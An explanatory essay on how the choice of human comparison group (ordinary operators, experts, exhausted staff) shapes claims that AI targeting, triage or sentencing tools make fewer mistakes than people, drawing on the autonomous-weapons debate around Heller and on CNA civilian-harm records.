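# Choosing a fair human baseline when judging AI errors in lethal decisions

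## What a human baseline is and why the choice matters

A human baseline is the level of human performance, measured or assumed, with which an AI system is compared. Armed forces, hospitals and courts use AI systems, or simpler statistical tools that do similar work, to help decide whom to strike, whom to treat first and how to sentence. When such a system makes mistakes, its defenders often answer that people make mistakes too, but whether the system performs better than people depends on which people it is compared with.

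In an invented example, a target-recognition system labels each vehicle in aerial images as military or civilian and is wrong in 3% of cases. Ordinary analysts looking at the same images are wrong in 5% of cases, senior specialists in 2%, and exhausted analysts at night in 9%.

| Who labels the images (invented figures) | Mistakes per 1,000 images | How the system compares |
|---|---|---|
| Target-recognition system | 30 | |
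| Senior specialists | 20 | 10 more mistakes |
| Ordinary analysts | 50 | 20 fewer mistakes |
| Exhausted analysts at night | 90 | 60 fewer mistakes |

The system is better than two of these groups and worse than one, so the meaning of "better than humans" depends on which humans are compared. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise two-thirds fewer mistakes (30 against 90), while an opponent could truthfully object that it makes 50% more mistakes than a specialist (30 against 20). Averaging the groups does not solve this, because the average depends on how many images each group handles. If specialists handle two-thirds of the images and ordinary analysts the rest, the unit errs in 3% of cases, the same as the system. The unit does better than the system if specialists handle a larger share, and worse if they handle a smaller one.

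Small differences in error rates add up at the pace of current warfare. The Maven Smart System, an AI-based targeting platform from Palantir, helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A difference of one percentage point over 13,000 decisions amounts to 130 mistakes.

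### Basic terms

A comparison class is a group of people in stated working conditions from whom an evaluator takes a human baseline. The ordinary and exhausted analysts in the example therefore form two comparison classes, even though they may be the same people ten hours apart.

Measuring an error rate also requires ground truth, the record of correct answers against which the evaluator scores each decision. This is easy to supply in a laboratory test, because whoever assembled the images can know what they show. After a real strike, someone has to determine the correct answers, often from the air and often on behalf of the side that fired.

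In targeting, a false positive occurs when a person or a system wrongly marks a protected person or object as a lawful target. A false negative occurs when they wrongly pass over a lawful target. The 3% in the example combines both kinds of error.

The choice of comparison group also matters in evaluations where nobody's life is at stake. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares language models with people at deciding whether the word "they" refers to one person or several. Local students with expertise in English were right 80.8% of the time. Crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, were right 69.0% of the time, and crowdworkers who had described themselves as experts in English did no better, at 68.5%. A model that scored 75% would therefore beat the crowdworkers but not the students. The researchers suspect that the recruiting platform had not explained clearly what expertise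 meant. Calling a baseline "expert" is weak evidence of skill until somebody has tested the people in it.

### Decisions in targeting, triage and sentencing

A targeting decision involves several people. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the steps that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps rehearses in its exercises. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. AI is used near the beginning, when Maven applies image-recognition algorithms to satellite and other sensor data to highlight possible targets for analysts. Maven then sends the strike request up the chain of command for approval. AI also makes targeting faster. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to choose or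 dismiss a thousand targets an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when staff cannot treat everyone at once. In a hospital emergency department, a nurse usually asks about the main complaint, measures pulse, breathing, blood pressure and temperature, and assigns an urgency level, often on a five-level scale such as the Emergency Severity Index. After a disaster, rescuers have perhaps a minute for each casualty and use coarser rules. Under START, a common method in the United States, they send everyone who can walk to one side, then check the others' breathing, circulation and ability to follow commands. AI software reads the vital signs and the patient's record and suggests an urgency level, or predicts who will need intensive care, and the nurse keeps or changes the suggestion.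 Under-triage, rating a patient as less urgent than they are, can kill by delaying treatment. Over-triage, the opposite mistake, takes up staff and beds that another patient may need more. Most patients would survive either kind of error.

When sentencing a convicted offender in the United States, the judge typically reads a report on the offence and the offender's history, hears both sides, and chooses a penalty within limits that statutes set and guidelines often narrow. The software used in sentencing is usually a risk-assessment tool. One of the best known, COMPAS, uses a questionnaire and a criminal record to score how likely someone is to reoffend. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long.

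The only sentencing decision that is lethal by design is the choice between death and a lesser penalty in a capital case. In most American states that keep the death penalty, a jury makes that choice at a separate hearing after the guilty verdict. Texas jurors must consider, among other things, whether the defendant would probably commit further violence, which is close to the prediction a risk tool makes. Most research on risk tools, however, concerns non-lethal decisions about bail, probation, length of imprisonment and parole. That research can show how people and software compare at predicting behaviour, but not how either would perform in a capital case, where the defendants are a small and unusual group and the jury's question is partly moral.

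### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends an action for a person to approve or reject. The triage and sentencing tools are decision-support systems too. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces, is similar and includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses much the same definition and treats decision-support software separately. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts landmines and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until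 they find a target, among the autonomous weapons already in use.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, draw the same distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons. Their examples of decision support include the Israeli systems Lavender, which ranks individuals by the threat they supposedly pose, and Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Their examples of autonomous weapons include missiles that home in on enemy radar. Some products have features of both, such as a Ukrainian module that can guide a drone to its target after jamming has cut off the operator. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

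The distinction determines what the human baseline is compared with. For an autonomous weapon, the comparison is with the weapon's own selection of targets. For a decision-support system, it is with the person and the software working together, whose joint error rate may be better or worse than that of either alone. If a specialist with a 2% error rate carefully checked every label from the invented 3% system, the pair might make mistakes less than 2% of the time. If a reviewer simply approved every label, the rate would stay at 3%.

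*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian harm monitoring group Airwars, tells a fictional story about the second kind of reviewer. Airwars says the types of technology it describes are already in service. In the story, software gives a 30-year-old man a risk score of seven out of ten, enough to classify him as an enemy fighter. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, reads only part of it and confirms the rating. The story shows how automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, could turn human approval into a formality, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

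### The rules of war that bear on error

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also lists them as customary law, which binds even states that never ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A civilian lorry that carries soldiers to the front in the morning may therefore regain its protection by the afternoon. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Attackers must also spare fighters who are surrendering or too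 badly wounded to fight. In case of doubt, the protocol presumes that a person is a civilian.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could foresee, not on how many people actually died.

Attackers must take precautions to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. On that reading, the law already involves comparing the machine with its alternatives.

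Because of these rules, counts of civilian deaths, errors and crimes measure different things. A lawful attack on a correctly identified target can kill people nearby. A misidentification, which is an attack on someone or something wrongly believed to be a lawful target, can happen after every feasible check and is not necessarily a crime. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, so this idealised commander is another possible baseline. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC maintains that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law, but accepts that well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm.

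### Questions any comparison must answer

A claim that an AI system makes fewer mistakes than people is incomplete unless it specifies which people, under what conditions, which mistakes are counted, how those mistakes are distributed, and what alternative the system is compared with.

Designers of AI tests disagree widely about which people a system should be compared with. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the share that a system outperforms. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at experimental research, uses a much stronger baseline. Its developers recruited 24 experienced researchers, paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, had at least two attempt every task, and took the best attempt as the baseline. A system could outperform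 most of the adults in the representative sample and still fail to match that baseline. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues for placing a system within the whole distribution of human performance, because a single "average person" or "expert" score depends heavily on the sample. For a hospital choosing triage software, though, the most important comparison is with its own nurses, who would otherwise do the work.

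Working conditions can change a baseline as much as expertise does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that in a well-known comparison on difficult medical diagnoses, the humans were generalist physicians without access to search. Physicians in practice look things up, so a baseline taken without search may understate how well they diagnose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls on developers to state how many people took part, what expertise they had, what time and resources they were given, and how their test differed from the AI's. The AI's test conditions need the same scrutiny. Soldiers working with Maven told Probasco that an algorithm's performance had dropped when the weather changed, so an error rate measured on clear days may not hold in fog.

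The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Thirty mistakes in 1,000 could be thirty civilian cars marked as military or thirty military trucks missed, and few people would give those equal weight. The same number of mistakes can also put different people at risk. Thirty human mistakes might be spread across many analysts and types of vehicle, while one model's thirty mistakes might all involve the same type of farm truck, so the residents of a farming district would bear nearly all the risk.

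The system's error rate does not measure what would have happened without it, as a case from Syria illustrates. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that software from Project Maven, the programme behind the present system, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, so the facts are still in dispute. The software was better than the human observers at detecting vehicles that night, but if Barakat's account is right,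 all three men would have been spared had it missed the vehicle too.

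## The argument that AI is acceptable if it makes fewer mistakes than people

Lawyers and philosophers have developed this argument mainly for autonomous weapons, but much of it also applies to decision-support systems.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, became the best-known early advocate of this argument in the late 2000s. He proposed programming the laws of war into robots as constraints on when they could fire, with a lock that only two people together could override, and called this approach "ethical autonomy". Arkin expected the robots to obey the law better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He called soldiers' record "dismal", citing a US Army mental-health survey among other evidence. He thought that using such robots could become a moral requirement because better compliance would save innocent lives.

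*Beyond the Ban* (Trabucco and Heller, 2022) summarises Arkin's six reasons for optimism. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait and gather information where a frightened soldier might shoot first. Its sensors will eventually outperform human eyesight. It doesn't feel hatred, fear, hunger or exhaustion, and it isn't prone to scenario fulfilment, the habit of ignoring new information that contradicts one's expectations. It can combine information from more sources, and do so faster. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report any crimes they commit.

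Several of these reasons describe human weaknesses that a robot lacks, but that isn't enough to show that it will make fewer mistakes. A machine that feels no fear can still mistake a tractor for a tank. Robots' reporting of crimes might even weaken the case for replacing soldiers, because soldiers who know that a robot is recording them may behave better, raising the standard a robot would have to beat.

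Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, made a much longer case in 2023. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that critics measure machines against an ideal soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Two replies appeared in a symposium on the article. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems), Bo (2025) doubts that anyone can meaningfully compare the mistakes of soldiers and machines. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) object that Heller is as generous to machines as he is harsh on people. Heller answered both replies in 2025 in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

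The argument has four steps:

1. What matters is how much harm comes to people whom the law protects, above all civilians.
2. The alternative to an autonomous weapon is soldiers as they are, not as critics imagine them.
3. In some combat situations, autonomous weapons will make fewer harmful mistakes than those soldiers.
4. In those situations, states may use them.

Heller thinks states may sometimes have to use autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, and he reads this as obliging a state to replace soldiers with them if that would reduce civilian harm.

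Heller usually measures success by compliance with international humanitarian law rather than by counting deaths, although lawful attacks can also kill civilians. He accepts that the law authorises a great deal of violence, but considers obeying it the best way to limit civilian casualties short of ending war.

### Objections to counting only harm

Some critics reject autonomous weapons whatever their error rate. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of killing someone, even if it is more accurate than a person. Heller answers that the machine makes no decision of its own, because the people who program and activate it have already decided what kinds of target it will attack. He adds that an objection to impersonal killing would also apply to artillery and bombing from 25,000 feet. Schwarz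 and Renic disagree, arguing that programming a weapon without knowing exactly whom it will kill is different from deciding in the moment to kill someone.

Heller's main reply is that anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on principle must reject them even if they would kill fewer civilians. He admits that he cannot refute someone who accepts that conclusion, but he doubts that many people would.

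In a 2016 article, the philosopher Robert Sparrow calls autonomous weapons evil in themselves because using them fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. But he also grants that if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops, there would be "a strong consequentialist case for their deployment". Heller counts Sparrow as a "soft" opponent who would change his mind if the evidence favoured the machines. That goes further than Sparrow's concession, which leaves open whether stronger objections could outweigh this case and how many lives the weapons would have to save.

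*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) raises an objection that applies even if autonomous weapons follow the law better than soldiers do. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not require them to. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell declined to shoot an enemy who was running along a parapet holding up his trousers, although the law allowed it. An autonomous weapon in his place would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the possibility that someone will hold back, whether from pity or on a whim, as part of the dignity of both people involved. They also fear that machines would attack every target the law allowed, whereas soldiers attack only some.

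This could change the verdict. Suppose that 1,000 enemy fighters and 1,000 civilians come within range of soldiers, and then the same numbers come within range of an autonomous weapon.

| Invented figures | Soldiers | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians attacked by mistake | 50 | 30 |
| Enemy fighters attacked | 900 | 1,000 |
| Everyone attacked | 950 | 1,030 |

The weapon makes 20 fewer mistakes but attacks 80 more people. Which does better depends on whether the 100 additional fighters count as harm.

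Heller had already answered other critics who based a version of this objection on compassion. He retells the story of British soldiers at Anzio, in the Second World War, who could have shot a German soldier enjoying the spring weather but scared him away. Their sergeant complained that the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller points out that a spared enemy may go on to kill, and that an army that often spared its enemies would lose. He also cites figures from the Vietnam War suggesting that about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy, and concludes that the mere possibility of mercy does not count for much against autonomous weapons. But those figures don't measure how often soldiers spared an enemy, and the 10% who didn't fire may have been frightened rather than merciful.

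Shany and Shereshevsky do not rule out comparing soldiers with machines. They accept that a dramatic reduction in harm could outweigh the loss of choice, and that their case would weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back as people do. They also see an important difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, which leave a person able to refuse. Part of their disagreement with Heller is therefore about how well a machine must perform, since Heller asks only that it do as well as soldiers and they would want a large improvement.

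### Real soldiers and ideal soldiers

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, imagines a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The organisation argues that a person could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, while a machine might detect only someone running and two armed individuals. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. Heller argues that this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

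The revised story shows that people who can judge well do not always do so. But each side has compared AI with the kind of soldier that suits its argument, and the exhausted recruit is no more typical than the calm soldier he replaces. Armies also send out rested and experienced soldiers, and neither story includes how often a family would meet each kind.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who opposes autonomous weapons, would rather spend the money on training soldiers to make better decisions. Heller replies that training rarely removes biases from decisions made in combat. His evidence includes an experiment in which Bruce Perrin and colleagues asked naval air-defence officers to judge the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. Experienced officers showed the same biases as novice trainees. If that held for targeting in general, it would hardly matter whether the baseline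 came from novices or veterans.

Besides training people, armies can improve decisions by changing the conditions in which they work. Heller argues that armies cannot choose the conditions in which their soldiers fight. That is largely true of infantry under fire, but much less so of analysts who look at drone footage far from the battlefield. Their commanders set the length of their shifts and the number of images they must review.

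Schwarz and Renic accuse Heller of idealising AI, and deny that critics think soldiers are mostly good or rational. Heller cites company figures, including 94.78% accuracy for a system that classifies photographs of consumer goods and nearly 95% for a scanner that detects weapons. Schwarz and Renic point out that the second figure comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They expect accuracy to be lower in war, where bad weather, camouflage and unfamiliar behaviour make images harder to interpret.

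Heller's critics also argue that comparing people and machines this way is unproductive, because it treats war as an engineering problem and judges people by standards designed for machines. Yet they insist that any comparison use machines as they actually perform. Heller challenges them on this tension. If they reject all comparison, he argues, they must oppose autonomous weapons even when soldiers would kill more civilians. If they only doubt that machines will do better, evidence could change their minds. He agrees that companies' claims deserve scepticism, and his critics are right on that point by his own standard, because a test that uses the performance of real soldiers must also use that of real machines.

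### Missing evidence about human mistakes

In 2022 Trabucco and Heller acknowledged that nobody had systematically compared how well soldiers and autonomous weapons comply with the law. They proposed making the comparison one legal rule at a time. For each rule, researchers would list the mental tasks needed to comply with it, then assess how well machines and soldiers perform those tasks now and how much each might improve. They could then identify the situations in which each is likely to do better.

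One of their examples is a civilian truck carrying building supplies through an area where enemy forces operate. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, a soldier or machine must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies and not ammunition. High accuracy at one of these tasks is not enough. A soldier or machine that got each of them right 95% of the time would get all four right in only about 81% of cases, if the mistakes were independent.

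In their other example, which really happened, American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group of women and girls cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy had attacked before. The women were using their headscarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers took them for men, and took the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one person and injured four, and the victims included children. Trabucco and Heller suggest that a machine would be less likely to make such mistakes, partly because people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. But a machine could also mistake a sickle for a gun, for instance if its training data contained few sickles.

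Bo, a researcher in international law, argues that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and that military secrecy makes evidence hard to obtain. She doubts that a meaningful comparison between AI and people is possible without a human benchmark. There is also no agreement on how many errors a machine may make, and its accuracy on a test sample may not hold in new circumstances.

Heller replies that psychological research on decisions indicates how likely soldiers are to make mistakes in combat, and that extensive statistics exist on how accurately they shoot. Neither kind of evidence gives the human error rate. Experiments can show that fear or fatigue makes mistakes more likely without showing how often soldiers make them in the field. Shooting statistics measure how often soldiers hit what they aim at, but not how often they aim at the wrong person.

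Heller cites two estimates of the share of civilian harm caused by misidentification. Gregory McNeal estimates that it caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Larry Lewis estimates that it caused 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Neither figure is an error rate, because calculating one would also require knowing how many people the soldiers identified correctly, including everyone they rightly left alone.

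Friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War shows how misleading a share can be. Trabucco and Heller report that it accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles destroyed, or 77%. If the Iraqis had destroyed another 100, the share would have fallen to 20% (27 of 135), even though the Americans had made the same number of mistakes.

Image recognition has improved since Heller wrote his 2023 article. This supports his prediction about machines but doesn't fill the gap in the evidence about soldiers.

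Bo also objects to treating a program's output as equivalent to human judgment. She argues that applying the rules on distinction and proportionality requires evaluating the context, not just recognising and classifying objects. Heller responds that much of the law deliberately depends on what soldiers can see. A fighter who privately wants to give up remains a lawful target until he raises his hands, waves a white flag or shows his intention in some other recognised way. Sparrow disagrees, arguing that recognising surrender means recognising an intention, because the signs of surrender vary between countries and military units. Heller answers that people are bad at recognising intentions too. He argues that if soldiers could reliably detect a false surrender, fighters would have stopped attempting it long ago.

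Heller's reply works best for rules that depend on visible signs, such as uniforms and white flags. It works less well for judgments of proportionality, which Heller himself considers often too subjective for people as well as machines. If he is right, these judgments often have no correct answer against which to score either one, and the claim that one makes fewer mistakes then has no clear meaning.

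### Heller's conditions for using a weapon

In his 2025 reply, Heller says that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon bears the burden of proving that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do. The weapon does not have to reach any fixed level of compliance, but it must pass this test in each combat situation separately. Heller expects that such weapons may outperform soldiers in the air and at sea in the near future, but says that outperforming them in close fighting in dense cities may take decades or never happen.

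In the 2023 article, Heller called it "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obeyed the law better than soldiers ever would. By 2025 he was more cautious, calling this a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Heller wants states to make the comparison before the fighting starts. Following the engineer M. L. Cummings, he calls for "meaningful human certification", in which people select lawful targets or kinds of target and make sure the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. Because they would work away from danger and with time to think, he expects them to judge better than someone supervising a weapon in combat. But they could not make the comparison without knowing how well soldiers perform. If data on this are missing, as Bo complains, then under Heller's own rule the state has not met its burden and may not use the weapon.

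A relative test can also make existing failings look acceptable. Heller applies such a test to accountability. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no war crime, even if the mistake is grossly negligent, so Heller sees no new gap in accountability when an autonomous weapon makes the same mistake and nobody is criminally responsible. Bo agrees that the gap already exists but argues that lawyers should try to close it rather than accept it as the standard.

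A lower error rate per attack also does not guarantee fewer mistakes overall. The objection that Heller finds most persuasive is that autonomous weapons would reduce casualties and so make it easier for democracies to go to war. Suppose a weapon cut the error rate from 5% to 3% but led a state to carry out 2,000 attacks instead of 1,000. The number of mistaken attacks would rise from 50 to 60. Heller replies that most weapons developed over the past century have made war easier, so this is really an objection to modern warfare. Even so, anyone who defends autonomous weapons by their consequences has to count the additional attacks.

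Bo would rather study how people and machines perform together, since that is how most armed forces plan to use AI. Heller agrees that such teams should be examined, but notes that some states will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers outright, and gives Ukraine as an example.

### Which soldiers set the standard

Even with these conditions, "at least as well as human soldiers" does not specify which soldiers. The hypothetical target-recognition system with a 3% error rate would meet the standard if compared with ordinary analysts, but not if compared with senior specialists. A state that can choose the comparison group can therefore meet its burden of proof easily.

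The sources that Heller cites for his standard do not agree on which soldiers the machine should be compared with. To show that even critics accept the comparison with soldiers, he quotes Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who describe the usual test as matching a "competent and conscientious human soldier". That is much harder than matching a terrified recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, and closer to the ideal soldier who, according to Heller, does not exist. He also quotes Heyns, who compares the machine with "the human alternatives", which could mean whichever soldiers are available.

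If an AI weapon is compared with the soldiers a state would otherwise send, the standard varies from one army to another. The same weapon could make fewer mistakes than one country's poorly trained conscripts but more than another country's professionals, so only the first country could use it. A weapon would also qualify more easily the worse a country's soldiers were.

Judging each combat situation separately narrows the choice of baseline but does not settle it, because armies partly create the situations their people work in. Suppose the exhausted analysts in the same example are wrong in 9% of cases only because their commander has put them on long shifts, and would be wrong in 5% after a night's sleep. A system with a 6% error rate would pass the test against the exhausted analysts but fail it against the same people when rested.

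## Ordinary operators and experts

The ordinary-operator baseline is the error rate of the people who currently do a task, working with their usual tools, workload and supervision. An evaluator measures it by counting the mistakes they make over a stated period and dividing by the number of decisions they make. The result is an average over decisions, so an analyst who labels 1,000 images carries ten times the weight of one who labels 100. If the first analyst labels n₁ images and gets a fraction e₁ of them wrong, the second labels n₂ and gets e₂ wrong, and so on, the baseline is:

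(n₁e₁ + n₂e₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

To average over people, the evaluator adds up the analysts' error rates and divides by the number of analysts, so everyone counts equally. The median operator is the one in the middle when the evaluator ranks everyone from fewest mistakes to most.

These figures can be far apart. In the target-recognition example, the system was wrong in 3% of cases and ordinary analysts in 5%. Suppose that, of ten ordinary analysts, eight are wrong in 2% of cases and two in 17%. The average across analysts is 5%, but the median is 2%. The system beats the average even though it makes more mistakes than eight of the ten analysts, because the two weakest raise the average by three percentage points.

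The average over decisions also depends on how the analysts share the work. The table shows what happens if they label 10,000 images between them.

| How the analysts share 10,000 images (invented figures) | Mistakes by the eight better analysts | Mistakes by the two weaker analysts | Average over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone labels 1,000 | 160 | 340 | 5% |
| The weaker two label only 200 each | 192 | 68 | 2.6% |
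| The weaker two rush and label 3,000 each | 80 | 1,020 | 11% |

The system would make 300 mistakes on the same images. Replacing the team with it would prevent 200 mistakes in the first case, add 40 in the second, and prevent 800 in the third. In all three cases, the average error rate across people is 5% and the median is 2%.

An evaluator needs the average over decisions to forecast how many mistakes a system will prevent. The median is more useful for judging whether the system is better than a typical member of staff. A large gap between the two suggests that a few people are making most of the mistakes, and that retraining or reassigning them may work better than buying software. If all ten analysts were wrong in only 2% of cases, they would make 200 mistakes, fewer than the system. The comparison can also mislead if supervisors send the hardest images to the best analysts, because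 their error rates then make them look less skilled than they are.

A minimum standard cannot substitute for any of these measurements. A US Army training task requires soldiers to name 28 of 40 combat vehicles correctly, according to an undated copy on the website Army Study Guide. A soldier can therefore pass with 30% of the answers wrong, but most who pass may do much better. Naming a vehicle's exact model is also harder than telling a tank from a lorry.

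### What casualty records measure

Much of what is publicly known about targeting mistakes in the field comes from the Center for Naval Analyses, now called CNA, a research organisation that studies military operations for the US government. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that CNA analysts have examined about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. The analysts adapted a method CNA had developed for friendly fire, reconstructing each incident from investigation reports, data from combat systems and press coverage.

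The US military had assumed that the civilians its forces harmed in Afghanistan were usually near a real target. CNA's analysts found that about half of the incidents were misidentifications. Measures the military introduced between 2006 and 2008 failed partly because they addressed the wrong problem, since a more precise bomb does not protect civilians whom the crew has mistaken for a target.

The 50% estimate that Heller cites, which also appears in CNA (2018), is a share of US-caused civilian casualties, not of incidents. If one strike kills 20 people standing near a real target and another kills one farmer mistaken for a fighter, misidentification accounts for half of the incidents but only one of the 21 deaths.

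Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into two types. In a misperception, soldiers mistake civilians for a threat because of how they look or behave. In a misassociation, soldiers attach correct information about a real target to the wrong people, for instance when a drone crew loses track of a fighter's vehicle and follows a civilian's instead. Software that recognises objects might prevent some misperceptions, but correctly labelling a vehicle as a white pickup truck doesn't help a crew that is following the wrong one.

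A strike in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province in February 2010 shows why it matters whom the baseline includes. A Predator drone crew and trained imagery analysts at another site watched two SUVs, later joined by a pickup truck, for about three and a half hours. The analysts' descriptions were generally less threatening than the ones the crew passed to the troops on the ground, who never learned that the analysts had reported children. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The analysts might have scored well if tested alone, but the ordinary operator in a decision to strike is a team, and its error rate includes mistakes in passing information along.

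CNA also reports that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003, or 17%. Like the Gulf War figure, this share depends on how much harm the enemy did. A single event can also change it substantially. At Nasiriyah, American A-10 aircraft attacked a company of Marines after hearing that there were no friendly forces north of a bridge, and killed at least ten. If the 19 include those ten, excluding the attack would reduce the share to 9 of 99, or 9%.

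Some of these mistakes attributed to humans began with a machine. In April 2003 a Patriot air-defence system misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator, who had not been monitoring the available information about the aircraft, ordered the firing units into operating mode. Seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. CNA uses the case to illustrate the limits of human judgment, but the same case could equally be used as evidence against automation.

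### Why these records do not give an error rate

Casualty records leave out harm that nobody reported or confirmed. JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a report from the US Joint Staff's lessons-learned division, says that reliable figures for Afghanistan exist only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. Larry Lewis, who wrote it, could find no Defense Department assessment of civilian casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also notes that harm is harder to confirm after air strikes, which caused the most casualties per incident in Afghanistan. The records are therefore probably least complete for air strikes.

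Casualty databases also leave out most correct decisions. Lewis and Ilachinski describe an attack helicopter whose crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected them of planting a bomb. The crew moved to get a better view, saw that they were children and did not fire. A casualty database would not record this correct identification.

When CNA had the data, it calculated a rate by dividing the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number of strikes. Unlike a count, the rate shows whether harm is falling only because there are fewer strikes. But it combines misidentification with harm to bystanders and excludes people whom soldiers considered attacking but spared. The rate also varies with the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation, so Lewis and Ilachinski warn that a higher rate does not necessarily reflect badly on a force.

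A record of strikes is weak evidence of how well soldiers recognise civilians, because it can miss errors and it omits the civilians they correctly left alone. Suppose that investigators find 10 cases of misidentification in 1,000 strikes, each involving one civilian, and miss another 10. The true figure is then 2% of strikes, double the recorded 1%. If the soldiers correctly left 4,000 civilians alone over the same strikes, they were wrong about 20 civilians in 4,020, or 0.5%. If they correctly left 200 alone, they were wrong about 20 in 220, or 9%.

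A well-measured baseline can still go out of date quickly. Lewis and Ilachinski report that after commanders in Afghanistan changed their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints in response to CNA's work, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling. Harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. A system that outperformed the troops of 2008 might not have outperformed those of 2011, who had better instructions but no new AI.

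In its 2018 report, CNA urged states to compare how often autonomous weapons and other weapons hit the wrong people. It argued that if the rate were lower for autonomous weapons, the law might treat using them as a feasible precaution. Heller reaches a similar conclusion, but both arguments depend on rates that casualty records rarely provide.

### The expert baseline and Project Maven

The expert baseline is the error rate of people selected for proven skill at the task, working with their usual tools and time. The proof should be a record of correct answers, whether the expert is an imagery analyst or a psychiatrist predicting violence in a death-penalty trial. People an evaluator might overlook can also have the relevant skill. In a case from February 2010 that CNA describes, US snipers killed a man who had climbed out of a ditch carrying what looked like a weapon. Afghan police beside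 them realised that he was a local farmer, so the police may have been the experts at telling farmers from fighters.

An evaluator must also say whether the baseline is an average expert, the best expert or a group. *TasteVal* used the best of at least two attempts at each task. If two experts each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail only 4% of the time. The best-of-two baseline is therefore far harder to beat than either expert alone, but it is realistic only if somebody can tell which attempt was better.

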